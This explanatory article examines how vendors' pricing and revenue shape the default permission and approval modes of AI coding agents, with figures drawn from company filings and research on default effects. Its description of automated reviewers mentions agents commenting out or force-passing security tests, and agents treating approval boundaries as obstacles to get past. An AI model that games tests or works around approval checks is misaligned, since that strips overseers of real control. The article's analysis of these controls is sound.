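# Commercial incentives behind the default autonomy levels of AI agents

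## What is a default autonomy level?

An AI agent's default autonomy level is how much it may do without asking a person, unless someone changes the settings. An agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools over many steps, for example to edit a file, run a command or open a web page. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own mistakes before a person sees them, so vendors build in points where it must stop and get permission. The vendor chooses the default, and many vendors earn more when their agents run longer, so the choice can affect their revenue as well as safety.

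Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being agentic as a matter of degree, based on how well a system can pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. It also distinguishes three parties: the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds and runs the product around it; and the user, who gives the system a goal. The deployer mostly decides the default autonomy level, though Anthropic and OpenAI both develop models and deploy agents built on them.

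### Prompts, modes, rules and sandboxes

The controls are easiest to see in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An approval prompt is a message that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. A permission mode is a named setting that determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code, including one in which the agent must ask before doing anything except reading and one in which it can do practically everything without asking.

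Users can adjust a mode with saved rules. An allow rule lets a class of actions run without a prompt. For example, `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude Code run a JavaScript project's test command without asking. An ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks an action outright. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The product enforces these rules, not the model. Telling the model in plain English to leave a folder alone affects what it attempts, but only a rule or a mode changes what the product allows.

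A sandbox limits what an agent can access or change. Codex uses the operating system to enforce a sandbox that, by default, restricts the agent's changes to the current project folder and blocks network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats sandboxing and approvals as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. A developer can loosen one and tighten the other, so an agent that never asks for approval may still be unable to reach the internet. Frequent approval requests don't necessarily restrict an agent either, because it may be able to take any action once someone approves it.

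### One failing test, four arrangements

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether a larger one works correctly. The agent has to read the test and the code behind it, run the test to see the error, edit a file and run the test again. Along the way, it finds that it needs to download a missing package. At the end, it pushes (sends) the change to the team's shared repository.

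Manual approval is a permission mode in which a person decides on most actions that change something. In Claude Code's version, the agent reads files freely but asks the developer before it runs tests, edits files, downloads anything or pushes code. If the developer chooses "Yes, don't ask again" at the first test run, Claude Code saves an allow rule and the second run goes ahead without a prompt.

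Under automated review, a second model decides whether an action goes ahead, is blocked or goes to a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Reads and edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer, apart from a few protected files, so it checks only the test command, the download and the push. If the developer has an allow rule for that exact test command, test runs skip the reviewer too, though Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one covering every shell command, while auto mode is on. By default, Anthropic lets the agent install packages that the project already declares and push to the project's own repository. The reviewer blocks the agent from commenting out or force-passing a test that guards security behaviour. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. On an ordinary bug, the developer may see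 nothing until the work is finished.

Codex, by contrast, runs automated review only on requests that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so it checks the download but not the edit or the test runs. OpenAI says the reviewer is a separate agent because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

In bypass mode, the agent edits, tests, downloads and pushes without anyone approving or reviewing its actions after the original request. Claude Code still stops for a few commands, including those that would delete the user's home directory. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where a mistake cannot damage the host machine.

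The remaining arrangement is sandboxed work without prompts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a Codex user can keep the sandbox and set the approval policy to "never". The agent then edits and tests without asking, and the test runner inherits the sandbox's limits. The download fails because the network is off, no prompt appears, and the agent does what it can without the package. The push fails for the same reason. Whoever configured the sandbox made those decisions in advance. Codex's standard preset for version-controlled projects uses the same sandbox, but the agent asks when it needs to go outside it.

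Claude Code has a sandbox too, which Anthropic leaves off by default. It covers shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools. A developer who turns it on in manual approval mode and allows sandboxed commands to run automatically would see a prompt for the edit but not for the test run.

### Five levels of autonomy

Permission modes describe the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, starts from the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and it names five levels after the role that remains for the user. Applied to the failing test, they look like this:

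- Operator (level 1): the developer tracks down the bug and the agent helps on request, for example by completing a line of code.
- Collaborator (level 2): the two split the work and talk often, and the developer can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and carries out the fix, and it comes to the developer for preferences and direction.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the developer only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
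- Observer (level 5): the developer can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act on an intention and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

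Its central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from the agent's capability and its environment. For example, if a user restarts a strong model in Manual mode after it has been fixing bugs in auto mode, it would do as well on a benchmark as before, but it now stops for approval at the first test run. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, accordingly gives the product a range from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode.

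Usage data give some support to the same view. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, the user base was growing fast, and Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells model use.

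The claim therefore holds, but manual approval lowers autonomy less than the number of prompts suggests. The agent still works out the cause of the failure, picks the file and writes the patch, while the developer answers yes or no. This is close to the approver's role at level 4, though the developer is asked far more often. An operator at level 1 would do the planning. A permission mode sets only where the agent stops, so a more capable model can do more of the thinking between stops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also raises the possibility that disengaged approvers will rubber-stamp requests, a problem related to approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many similar prompts.

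Model capability matters more at higher autonomy levels. Anthropic does not offer auto mode on older models such as Sonnet 4.5. According to the essay, a weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, but on harder ones small errors compound when nobody intervenes. A vendor can freely set a strong model to a low autonomy level. It can also set a weak model to a high one, but the model will make more mistakes.

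### Range, policy and habit

A default autonomy level is the setting, out of several available, that an agent uses when nobody has chosen another. When a terminal session starts, Claude Code checks for an instruction typed at launch, then for a settings file, and uses its built-in default only if it finds neither. That default is now auto mode for most interactive sessions, so a developer who does nothing gets automated review but can still choose manual approval.

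Some products give users little choice of autonomy level. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by using them as an ordinary customer would. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser. It makes little sense to say that users have accepted a default when they have no other setting to choose.

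An employer can also override the vendor's default. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the starting mode for the whole organisation, though staff can still switch to another mode. The administrator can also disable auto mode, which removes it from everyone's menu. If a developer's sessions open in manual approval, the employer may therefore have chosen that setting rather than Anthropic.

An agent may also pause when no permission mode requires it to. Faced with the failing test, it may stop to ask whether the test or the code is wrong. This behaviour comes from the model, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Seeking approval or confirmation before an action accounted for 11%. Shavit and colleagues recommended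 such clarifying questions as a default behaviour, but noted that too many make a product tiresome to use.

A vendor can bundle the setting that controls approval prompts with the model's habit of asking clarifying questions, though the two are separate. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A developer who switches to auto mode to avoid prompts about test runs may also not be asked whether the test was right in the first place.

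### Friction

Two products can start at the same autonomy level but differ in how hard it is to change. In a Claude Code terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once switches a session from auto mode to Manual mode. Claude Code also adds the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to its prompts for shell commands, so users see the option to leave Manual mode when a prompt interrupts them. Starting every terminal session in Manual mode takes more effort because the developer has to edit a settings file. Bypass mode is the hardest to enter at first, since a user must enable it at launch and accept a warning about responsibility for unchecked actions. Claude Code saves the acceptance, so later sessions skip the warning.

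The names of settings matter as well. OpenAI calls Codex's unrestricted sandbox setting "danger-full-access", which sounds like a warning, but the option that removes both the sandbox and approvals has the alias "--yolo", which sounds more like encouragement to take the risk. In Claude Code's settings files, the value for Manual mode is still `default`, although Manual is no longer the default in most interactive sessions. A setting can also give users less control than its label implies. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. The only other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting guaranteed a prompt every time. They could observe these products only from the outside, and the behaviour may have changed since.

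It is easy to overlook how long a permission lasts. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic documented in May 2026, choosing "Yes, don't ask again" approved a shell command permanently in that project, but approved file edits only until the end of the session. One click while fixing the test could therefore loosen the rules for every later session in that folder. If permissions accumulate like this, the agent's actual autonomy level rises with use, even though the vendor has changed nothing. Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor carries a choice of Manual or Auto mode over to the next conversation, but a choice of bypass mode applies only to the current one. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found that a reopened session kept its access to a folder, and that they could not withdraw that access from inside the app.

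## When does more autonomy earn a vendor more money?

An agent that stops less often can do more work in a day. Each step uses tokens, the units of text by which vendors measure and bill model use, and the vendor pays for the computing power to process them. A looser default therefore tends to raise the vendor's costs whatever the pricing, but it raises revenue only if the customer's plan charges for the extra tokens. The vendor may profit from one developer and lose money on another who runs the same agent in the same permission mode.

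### Four ways to charge

Under metered pricing, the customer pays for each token. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists the company's Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $20 per million output tokens (text it writes). If a token sells for p and costs the vendor c to serve, T extra tokens of agent work add T × (p − c) to profit. Anthropic also charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active on its hosted service, but that is the price of only 4,000 Opus 5.5 output tokens, so most of the revenue comes from tokens.

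A flat-rate plan charges a fixed periodic fee for use up to stated limits. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and Claude Max $100 or $200. Each extra token a subscriber uses costs the vendor money but brings in no more revenue, so the most profitable subscribers are those who renew but rarely use the product. Usage limits cap how much the vendor can lose on those who use it more.

Credits combine a flat fee with usage-based pricing. The customer pays a monthly fee F for an allowance of A tokens and can buy more at a price of p per token once tasks have used it up. A long unattended run can therefore cost the vendor money early in the month, when the allowance covers it, and earn the vendor money later, when the customer is buying extra tokens.

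A vendor can also charge per task. OpenAI's rate card for business customers on credits lists about 50 credits for a deep research task, in which the model searches the web at length and writes a report. The price is the same however many steps the agent takes, so extra steps only add to the vendor's costs. OpenAI charges that fee for the attempt. If a vendor were paid only for completed tasks, an unanswered approval prompt would delay its revenue, and a risky shortcut that got the job accepted would bring it in sooner. Such a vendor would have an incentive to interrupt users rarely and use few tokens.

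### What a waiting prompt is worth

Suppose a hypothetical task takes 100 tool calls of 20 seconds each, or 2,000 seconds. If manual approval stops the agent 16 times, and each prompt waits 90 seconds because the developer is doing something else, the waiting adds 1,440 seconds, for a total of 3,440. Without prompts, the agent could do up to 1.72 times as much work in the same time (3,440 / 2,000).

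The ratio is 1 plus waiting time divided by working time, so it depends heavily on whether the developer is at the desk. A developer who watches the screen and answers each of the 16 prompts in ten seconds loses only 160 seconds, and the ratio falls to 1.08. If one of the prompts appears just as the developer leaves for an hour's lunch, the ratio rises to about 3.5.

To convert this into money, suppose each tool call makes the model reread 20,000 tokens of the earlier session, read 500 new ones and write 200. For its GPT-6.2 Sol model, OpenAI charges 50 credits per million input tokens, 2.5 per million for cached input (text that the model has recently processed) and 250 per million for output. The task would then cost 5 credits for rereading, 2.5 for new input and 5 for output. The total of 12.5 is within the 2 to 15 credits that OpenAI gives for a typical Codex task on this model. According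 to Morph, which publishes a guide to Codex prices, a credit is worth 4 cents, so the task would cost 50 cents.

A developer who ran such tasks back to back, eight hours a day for 20 days, would finish about 167 with prompts and 288 without. The monthly bill would rise from about $84 to $144. Real developers don't keep one agent busy all day, but the amounts are realistic, since OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month.

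The vendor gets the extra $60 only if the developer has another 120 or so tasks to hand over. A developer with one bug to fix pays 50 cents either way, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits. On a flat-rate plan, the 120 extra tasks would bring in nothing, and the vendor would have to pay for the computing.

The 1.72 limit also applies only when a developer runs one agent at a time. Many developers run several, so that one works while another waits. They still have to answer 16 prompts per task, which limits how many tasks they can run. Removing the prompts removes that constraint, so usage can grow by much more than 1.72 times. OpenAI lists the number of concurrent Codex instances and automations among the factors that raise a customer's bill.

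Developers who spend much of the day approving an agent's actions also have less reason to pay for speed. OpenAI charges twice the standard credit rate for fast mode. If fast mode halved the time of every tool call in the example, it would save 1,000 seconds, which is half the length of the task without prompts but only 29% of its length with them.

The calculation leaves out the main purpose of a prompt, which is to stop bad actions. Suppose the developer notices at the twentieth tool call that the agent is rewriting the wrong file, and cancels the task. A vendor on metered pricing loses the revenue from the other 80 calls. In the short run, such a vendor earns as much from wasted work as from useful work, but customers see the bill and can leave, which limits how much it can gain this way.

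### How coding products charge

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, reversed its incentive when it changed the pricing of its Copilot assistant in 2026. Until then, Copilot plans counted "premium requests". GitHub (2026) explained that a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, that it had absorbed much of the growing cost, and that this was no longer sustainable. It announced the change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). Since 1 June, Copilot has counted tokens and deducted credits at each model's listed rates.

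Before June, a default that let Copilot run longer without asking would mostly have cost GitHub money. Now the customer pays once the included credits are gone. GitHub had an interest in its explanation, which helped justify higher bills for heavy users, but the explanation fits how flat pricing works. Subscribers on annual Pro and Pro+ plans kept request-based pricing until their plans expired, though GitHub increased the number of requests that models use up.

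The plans keep some of the old incentive, because GitHub still gains when subscribers use less than their allowance. A $10 Copilot Pro subscription includes $10 of credits, so a subscriber who uses $4 worth has paid for $6 of computing that GitHub never has to supply. Businesses can pool their credits, which leaves fewer of them unused. An administrator can also set a budget for the company, a cost centre or a single user, and if that budget is a hard cap, it limits what the vendor can earn from a default that allows more autonomy.

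OpenAI sells Codex through several of these models at once. Under *Codex Pricing*, as of May 2026, subscribers got a limited number of messages per five-hour window and could buy credits if they ran out. *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that on personal plans, the included usage is always used up before any credits. *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) introduced Codex-only seats for businesses, with no fixed fee and no rate limits, so that small groups could start pilots and expand. OpenAI closed these seats to new Business customers in June, less than three months later, but existing ones continue.

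| Plan | Fixed fee | Included use | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 a month | $10 of credits | Buy more credits |
| Copilot Business | $19 per user a month | $19 of credits per user, pooled | The company pays published rates or caps spending |
| Codex with ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | Messages per five-hour window, plus weekly limits | Buy credits, upgrade, use a smaller model or wait |
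| Codex-only business seat | None | None | All use draws on purchased credits |
| Claude Enterprise, self-service | From $20 per seat a month | None | All use costs standard token rates |

OpenAI does not charge for automated review when a user signs in with a ChatGPT account, and the checks don't count towards usage limits. This is good for safety because it removes a financial reason to choose bypass mode over a reviewed one. The policy would also make commercial sense to a vendor that cared only about revenue, because the free review keeps a metered agent running.

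Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, is in a different position because it has relied on other companies' models. When a Cursor user's agent runs on Claude, Cursor has to pay Anthropic much of what an extra hour brings in. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download. Running such a model gives a coding platform more control over its costs, so Cursor can earn a larger margin on the same hour of agent work at the same price to the user.

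### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the best public evidence on how a large agent vendor earns its money. The company filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares, and amended it on 2 November to add unaudited third-quarter results. Anthropic wrote it to attract investors, but misstatements in a securities filing carry legal liability, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a product announcement.

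In 2025, Anthropic took in $3.80 billion from usage-based charges and $0.79 billion from subscriptions, a split of about 83% to 17%. These figures come from an analysis by 华尔街见闻, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (roughly, "Having read the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"), and add up to the $4.585 billion that Sacra gives for the year's total revenue. In the first half of 2026, usage brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), also puts the usage-based share at roughly 80%.

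Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore rises when customers use more tokens. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, one of the firm's analysts says that customers deploy more agents that complete more steps, and pay Anthropic for the extra tokens.

But the 80% overstates how much revenue depends on Anthropic's own defaults. It includes sales to companies that build their own products on Claude, such as a retailer's customer-service bot, which Claude Code's permission modes don't affect. About 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscriptions include plans for organizations (Team and Enterprise) as well as individuals (Pro and Max). They are also growing faster than usage-based sales, and by Sacra's figures they reached 21% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026.

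Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, a figure that appears in both versions of its filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so 900% means they pay about nine times as much. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic excludes Pro and Max subscribers on the grounds that a fixed price cannot show the expansion and contraction the measure is meant to capture. The figure therefore covers only customers whose spending can grow with use. More staff with access, better models and new products could all have contributed to the increase, so the figure does not show how much autonomy earns.

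The filing also reports that Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent under $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's article leaves out the 5% and wrongly applies the multiple to Claude Code users in general. The filing compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of others, and people with a lot of code to write would spend more in any permission mode. Still, the figures show how much one heavy agent user can be worth on a metered contract.

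Cheaper models, however, reduce a vendor's revenue from each task. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by approximately 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer whose tasks cost 40% less has to run 1.67 times as many to spend the same amount. In the invented example, removing the prompts made room for up to 1.72 times as many tasks. If the developer filled all of that time, the bill would be about 3% higher than before both changes. A vendor that keeps making each task cheaper needs customers to delegate more tasks to maintain its revenue, and fewer interruptions make that easier.

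Anthropic's headline growth figure, its "run-rate revenue", gives metered use extra weight. Willison (2026) quotes a definition that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. If that is right, an extra $1 million of metered agent use in four weeks adds $13 million to the figure, while the same amount of extra use by flat-rate subscribers adds nothing.

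Anthropic's legal form may weaken these incentives. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore give up revenue for safety, but the legal form does not determine which permission mode they should choose.

### When extra use stops paying

An extra hour of metered work is profitable only if it sells for more than it costs to serve. Anthropic's metered work seems to meet that condition on average. Kahn reports that serving customers' tokens cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That average includes both subscriptions and metered use, and it excludes the much larger sum that Anthropic spends on computing for research.

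When a vendor has to rent expensive capacity to meet demand, an additional hour of computing can cost far more than the average hour, and the vendor earns less from each additional run. In the third quarter, Anthropic moved from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

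The filing also states that demand exceeds the available computing power. In a shortage, Anthropic may be giving Pro subscribers computing time that it could have sold to metered customers. 华尔街见闻 infers that individuals lose out as a result, but acknowledges that the filing does not explain how Anthropic divides its capacity.

The shortage may not last. Rijo reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Kahn, Anthropic must pay cloud providers much of what it has promised them, however much its customers use, but those customers can often cut their usage at short notice. When a company has to pay for a chip anyway, running an agent on it costs little more than leaving it idle. Long-term commitments therefore strengthen the incentive to increase usage, even on flat-rate plans if heavier use leads to upgrades.

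Customers push back when bills get too high. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous, so it is weak evidence for the amount. In the same article, Matt Rogers, the head of the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's accounts already reflect price competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

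A vendor on metered pricing wants customers to use its agent more, but not so much that they impose a cap or leave. The vendor gains more from useful work that the customer was happy to delegate than from a surprise bill for an agent that ran all night.

### Engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product and how reliably they come back. For a social network, it mostly means screen time, because advertisers pay for attention. An agent, however, can work while its user is asleep. Removing approval prompts may increase the hours the agent works and reduce the minutes its user spends looking at it, so screen time is a poor measure of what the agent earns its vendor. Engagement makes money for an agent vendor mainly because engaged users renew, upgrade and bring the product to work.

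Usage limits are the most direct way for vendors to turn engagement into revenue. According to OpenAI, long-running tasks and extended sessions use significantly more of a Codex allowance per message than small scripts do. In May 2026, a Plus subscriber got between 15 and 80 messages per five hours on the GPT-5.5 model, depending largely on the size of the tasks. An agent that runs longer on each message brings its user to the limit sooner, and OpenAI then offers to sell the user credits. Extra autonomy, which only adds to OpenAI's costs while the user stays within the flat-rate plan, can therefore lead to a sale.

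The higher tiers are less clearly profitable. In the same price list, the $100 Pro plan gave five times the Plus allowance for five times the price, while the $200 plan gave 20 times the allowance for ten times the price, so the heaviest subscribers paid half as much per unit of use. OpenAI would lose money on some of them if they used their full allowance, though it would also keep them from moving to a competitor.

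Usage limits can also damage trust. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has changed usage limits, may do so again, and has been accused of disclosing such changes inadequately. When an allowance runs out early, a subscriber can't easily tell whether the vendor reduced it or the agent did more work per request.

Free and cheap plans can pay off later through company contracts. Anthropic counts the computing it gives free users as a sales and marketing expense, along with advertising, staff and fees to its cloud partners. These expenses came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the filing, developers and other professionals try Claude on their own, get used to it and then press their employers to adopt it. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months grew from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.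 Sacra calculates that they account for 74% of revenue over that period.

This gives a vendor a reason to reduce prompts even for users it loses money on. A developer who finds the agent pleasant to use on a $20 plan may later help sell a metered contract worth thousands of times as much. Anthropic concedes that the conversion may fail and that it may lose paying subscribers by offering free access. The order in which Anthropic changed the defaults on its plans and its stated reasons for the changes are relevant to whether it acted on this incentive.

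Fewer prompts could plausibly make users more loyal, but this is hard to check from outside. Anthropic's filing doesn't give daily or monthly user numbers or a count of paying subscribers, and its retention figure leaves out the individuals whose habits matter most here. Users may also quickly abandon an agent that deletes their work, so a vendor that cares about retention has a reason to keep the prompts that prevent serious damage.

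### Agents that someone else pays for

Advertising, commissions and platform revenue change the calculation, because the user no longer pays for the agent's work and every token is a cost to the vendor. Sacra reports that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and Go tiers, while Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising model in the filing. Advertisers gain nothing from an agent that works unattended, so a vendor that funded an agent through advertising would have a reason to bring people back to the screen, which approval prompts do.

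A browsing agent can also bring in revenue for its vendor's other products. Sacra points out that Google can build its Gemini models into Search, Android and the Chrome browser. If an agent in Chrome sends people to Google's own services, Google may benefit even when it charges nothing for the task. In that case, how long the agent runs matters less to Google than which sites it visits.

When a vendor earns commission on a shopping agent's orders, the prompt before payment affects its income most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vendor receives 2% of a $150 order, or $3, and spends 20 cents on computing. If asking "Buy this?" makes one shopper in ten give up, the vendor loses an average of 30 cents per order, more than it spends on computing for the whole task. It therefore has a strong reason to remove that prompt, even though the prompt protects the user's money, and little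 reason to care how many pages the agent reads. The vendor may also earn more if the agent picks a product with a higher commission, so letting the agent choose without asking creates a conflict of interest. A vendor that charges for tokens has no similar financial interest in which file a coding agent edits.

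## How strongly do defaults shape what people do?

A vendor such as Anthropic or OpenAI gains from a looser default permission mode only if it changes which mode developers end up using. The effect on safety depends largely on the same thing. For more than two decades, psychologists and economists have measured how defaults influence choices, mostly about money and health. They define the default effect as the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default, minus the share who end up with it when they have to ask for it.

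### Effort, advice and the status quo

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that changing it takes effort. Someone who wants another option has to find the setting, understand the alternatives and make the change. Many people never compare the options and only check whether the default is good enough.

People may also take a default as advice if they trust whoever set it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organization behind them. A developer who installs Claude Code and finds it in auto mode could reasonably infer that Anthropic considers the mode safe for ordinary work.

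The remaining explanation is that people judge alternatives against what they already have, and a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. In one experiment, calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive even though the label was arbitrary. A developer who starts in auto mode might therefore see manual approval as a loss of speed, while one who starts in manual approval might see auto mode as a loss of control.

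Defaults have more influence when the options are confusing and people are unsure what they want, according to *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013). New Claude Code users face a confusing mix of modes, rules and sandbox settings, and they don't yet know how often the agent will ask for permission or make a mistake.

### Pensions and organ donation

The best-known evidence comes from workplace pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who joined a large US company before and after it began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), a retirement plan that employees pay into from their salaries. Everyone could join or leave the plan in both periods, so the change affected only what happened if they did nothing. Participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86%.

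The company also had to preset how much people paid in and which fund the money went to. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled employees kept both settings, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. The default therefore influenced how much people saved, as well as helping them carry out plans they already had. Some might have saved more if they had needed to fill in a form to enroll.

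A before-and-after comparison at one employer cannot rule out every other cause, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Willis cites a 2007 study by the investment company Vanguard in which more than 85% of new hires participated under automatic enrolment, nearly double the earlier rate.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new US state, and then let them accept or change their preset organ donor status. When the preset was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when it was to donate, according to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*.

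The same researchers also compared countries. Consent rates were in the high nineties where people had to opt out, and far lower where they had to sign up. The experiment isolates the effect of the default, but its participants made a hypothetical choice with no consequences. The national figures come from real consent systems, but the countries differ in other ways, and opt-out countries count people who do nothing as consenting. Neither the experiment nor the country comparison measures how many transplants took place.

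### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by an average of about 27 percentage points. For comparison, an earlier meta-analysis of healthy-eating nudges, such as smaller plates and nutrition labels, found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

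The results varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. The researchers speculate that this is because people have weaker preferences about products.

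To test the three explanations, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects when the design suggested a recommendation or a status quo, but effort made no detectable difference. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, however, so this is weak evidence about whether effort matters in practice. Real institutions do vary it. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The difference between pressing one key and editing a settings file is similar but smaller, and we can't tell from the meta-analysis how much it matters.

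Published averages can also be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias with trim-and-fill, a method that assumes results should scatter evenly around the average and adds hypothetical studies where some seem to be missing. It added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80, which suggests that, if anything, large effects were underreported. A second test found no significant asymmetry in the scatter, but the researchers urged caution because that test can mislead when results vary this much.

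A dispute in 2022 cast doubt on such averages. Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of choice architecture and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using models in which a study's chance of publication depends on its result, and the estimate fell to 0.04.

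The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat unpublished results, which no statistical method can observe directly. The lower figure is also an average of very different interventions, including reminders, information labels and defaults. Maier and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that contains defaults. They also found that effects varied enough that some nudges could work well even if the average one did nothing.

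The pension result does not depend on that average, because it comes from real employees and a large change in their behaviour. The dispute is a good reason not to use 0.68, or 27 percentage points, as a forecast for untested settings, and none of the 58 datasets covered AI agent permissions.

Time pressure may affect how strongly an agent's default settings shape what people do. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one of them preregistered and on a nationally representative sample. The default had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. Developers often meet a permission setting when it is hard to compare the options carefully, because they have just installed an agent and want to start work, or because a prompt has interrupted them.

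### Overdrafts and slippery defaults

Nobody tries to talk employees out of a pension default, because the employer, the pension provider and most employees all benefit when more people join. Willis, a law professor, examined what happens when a firm loses money if customers keep the default. She calls a default "slippery" if fewer people keep it than its designers intended.

Her main case is overdrafts on US bank accounts. Banks used to let customers overdraw with a debit card and charged an average of $27 each time. For a $20 purchase repaid after a week, the fee equals annual interest of more than 7,000% (27 / 20 × 365 / 7 × 100). Customers paid an estimated $20 billion in 2009 for overdrafts on card purchases and cash withdrawals.

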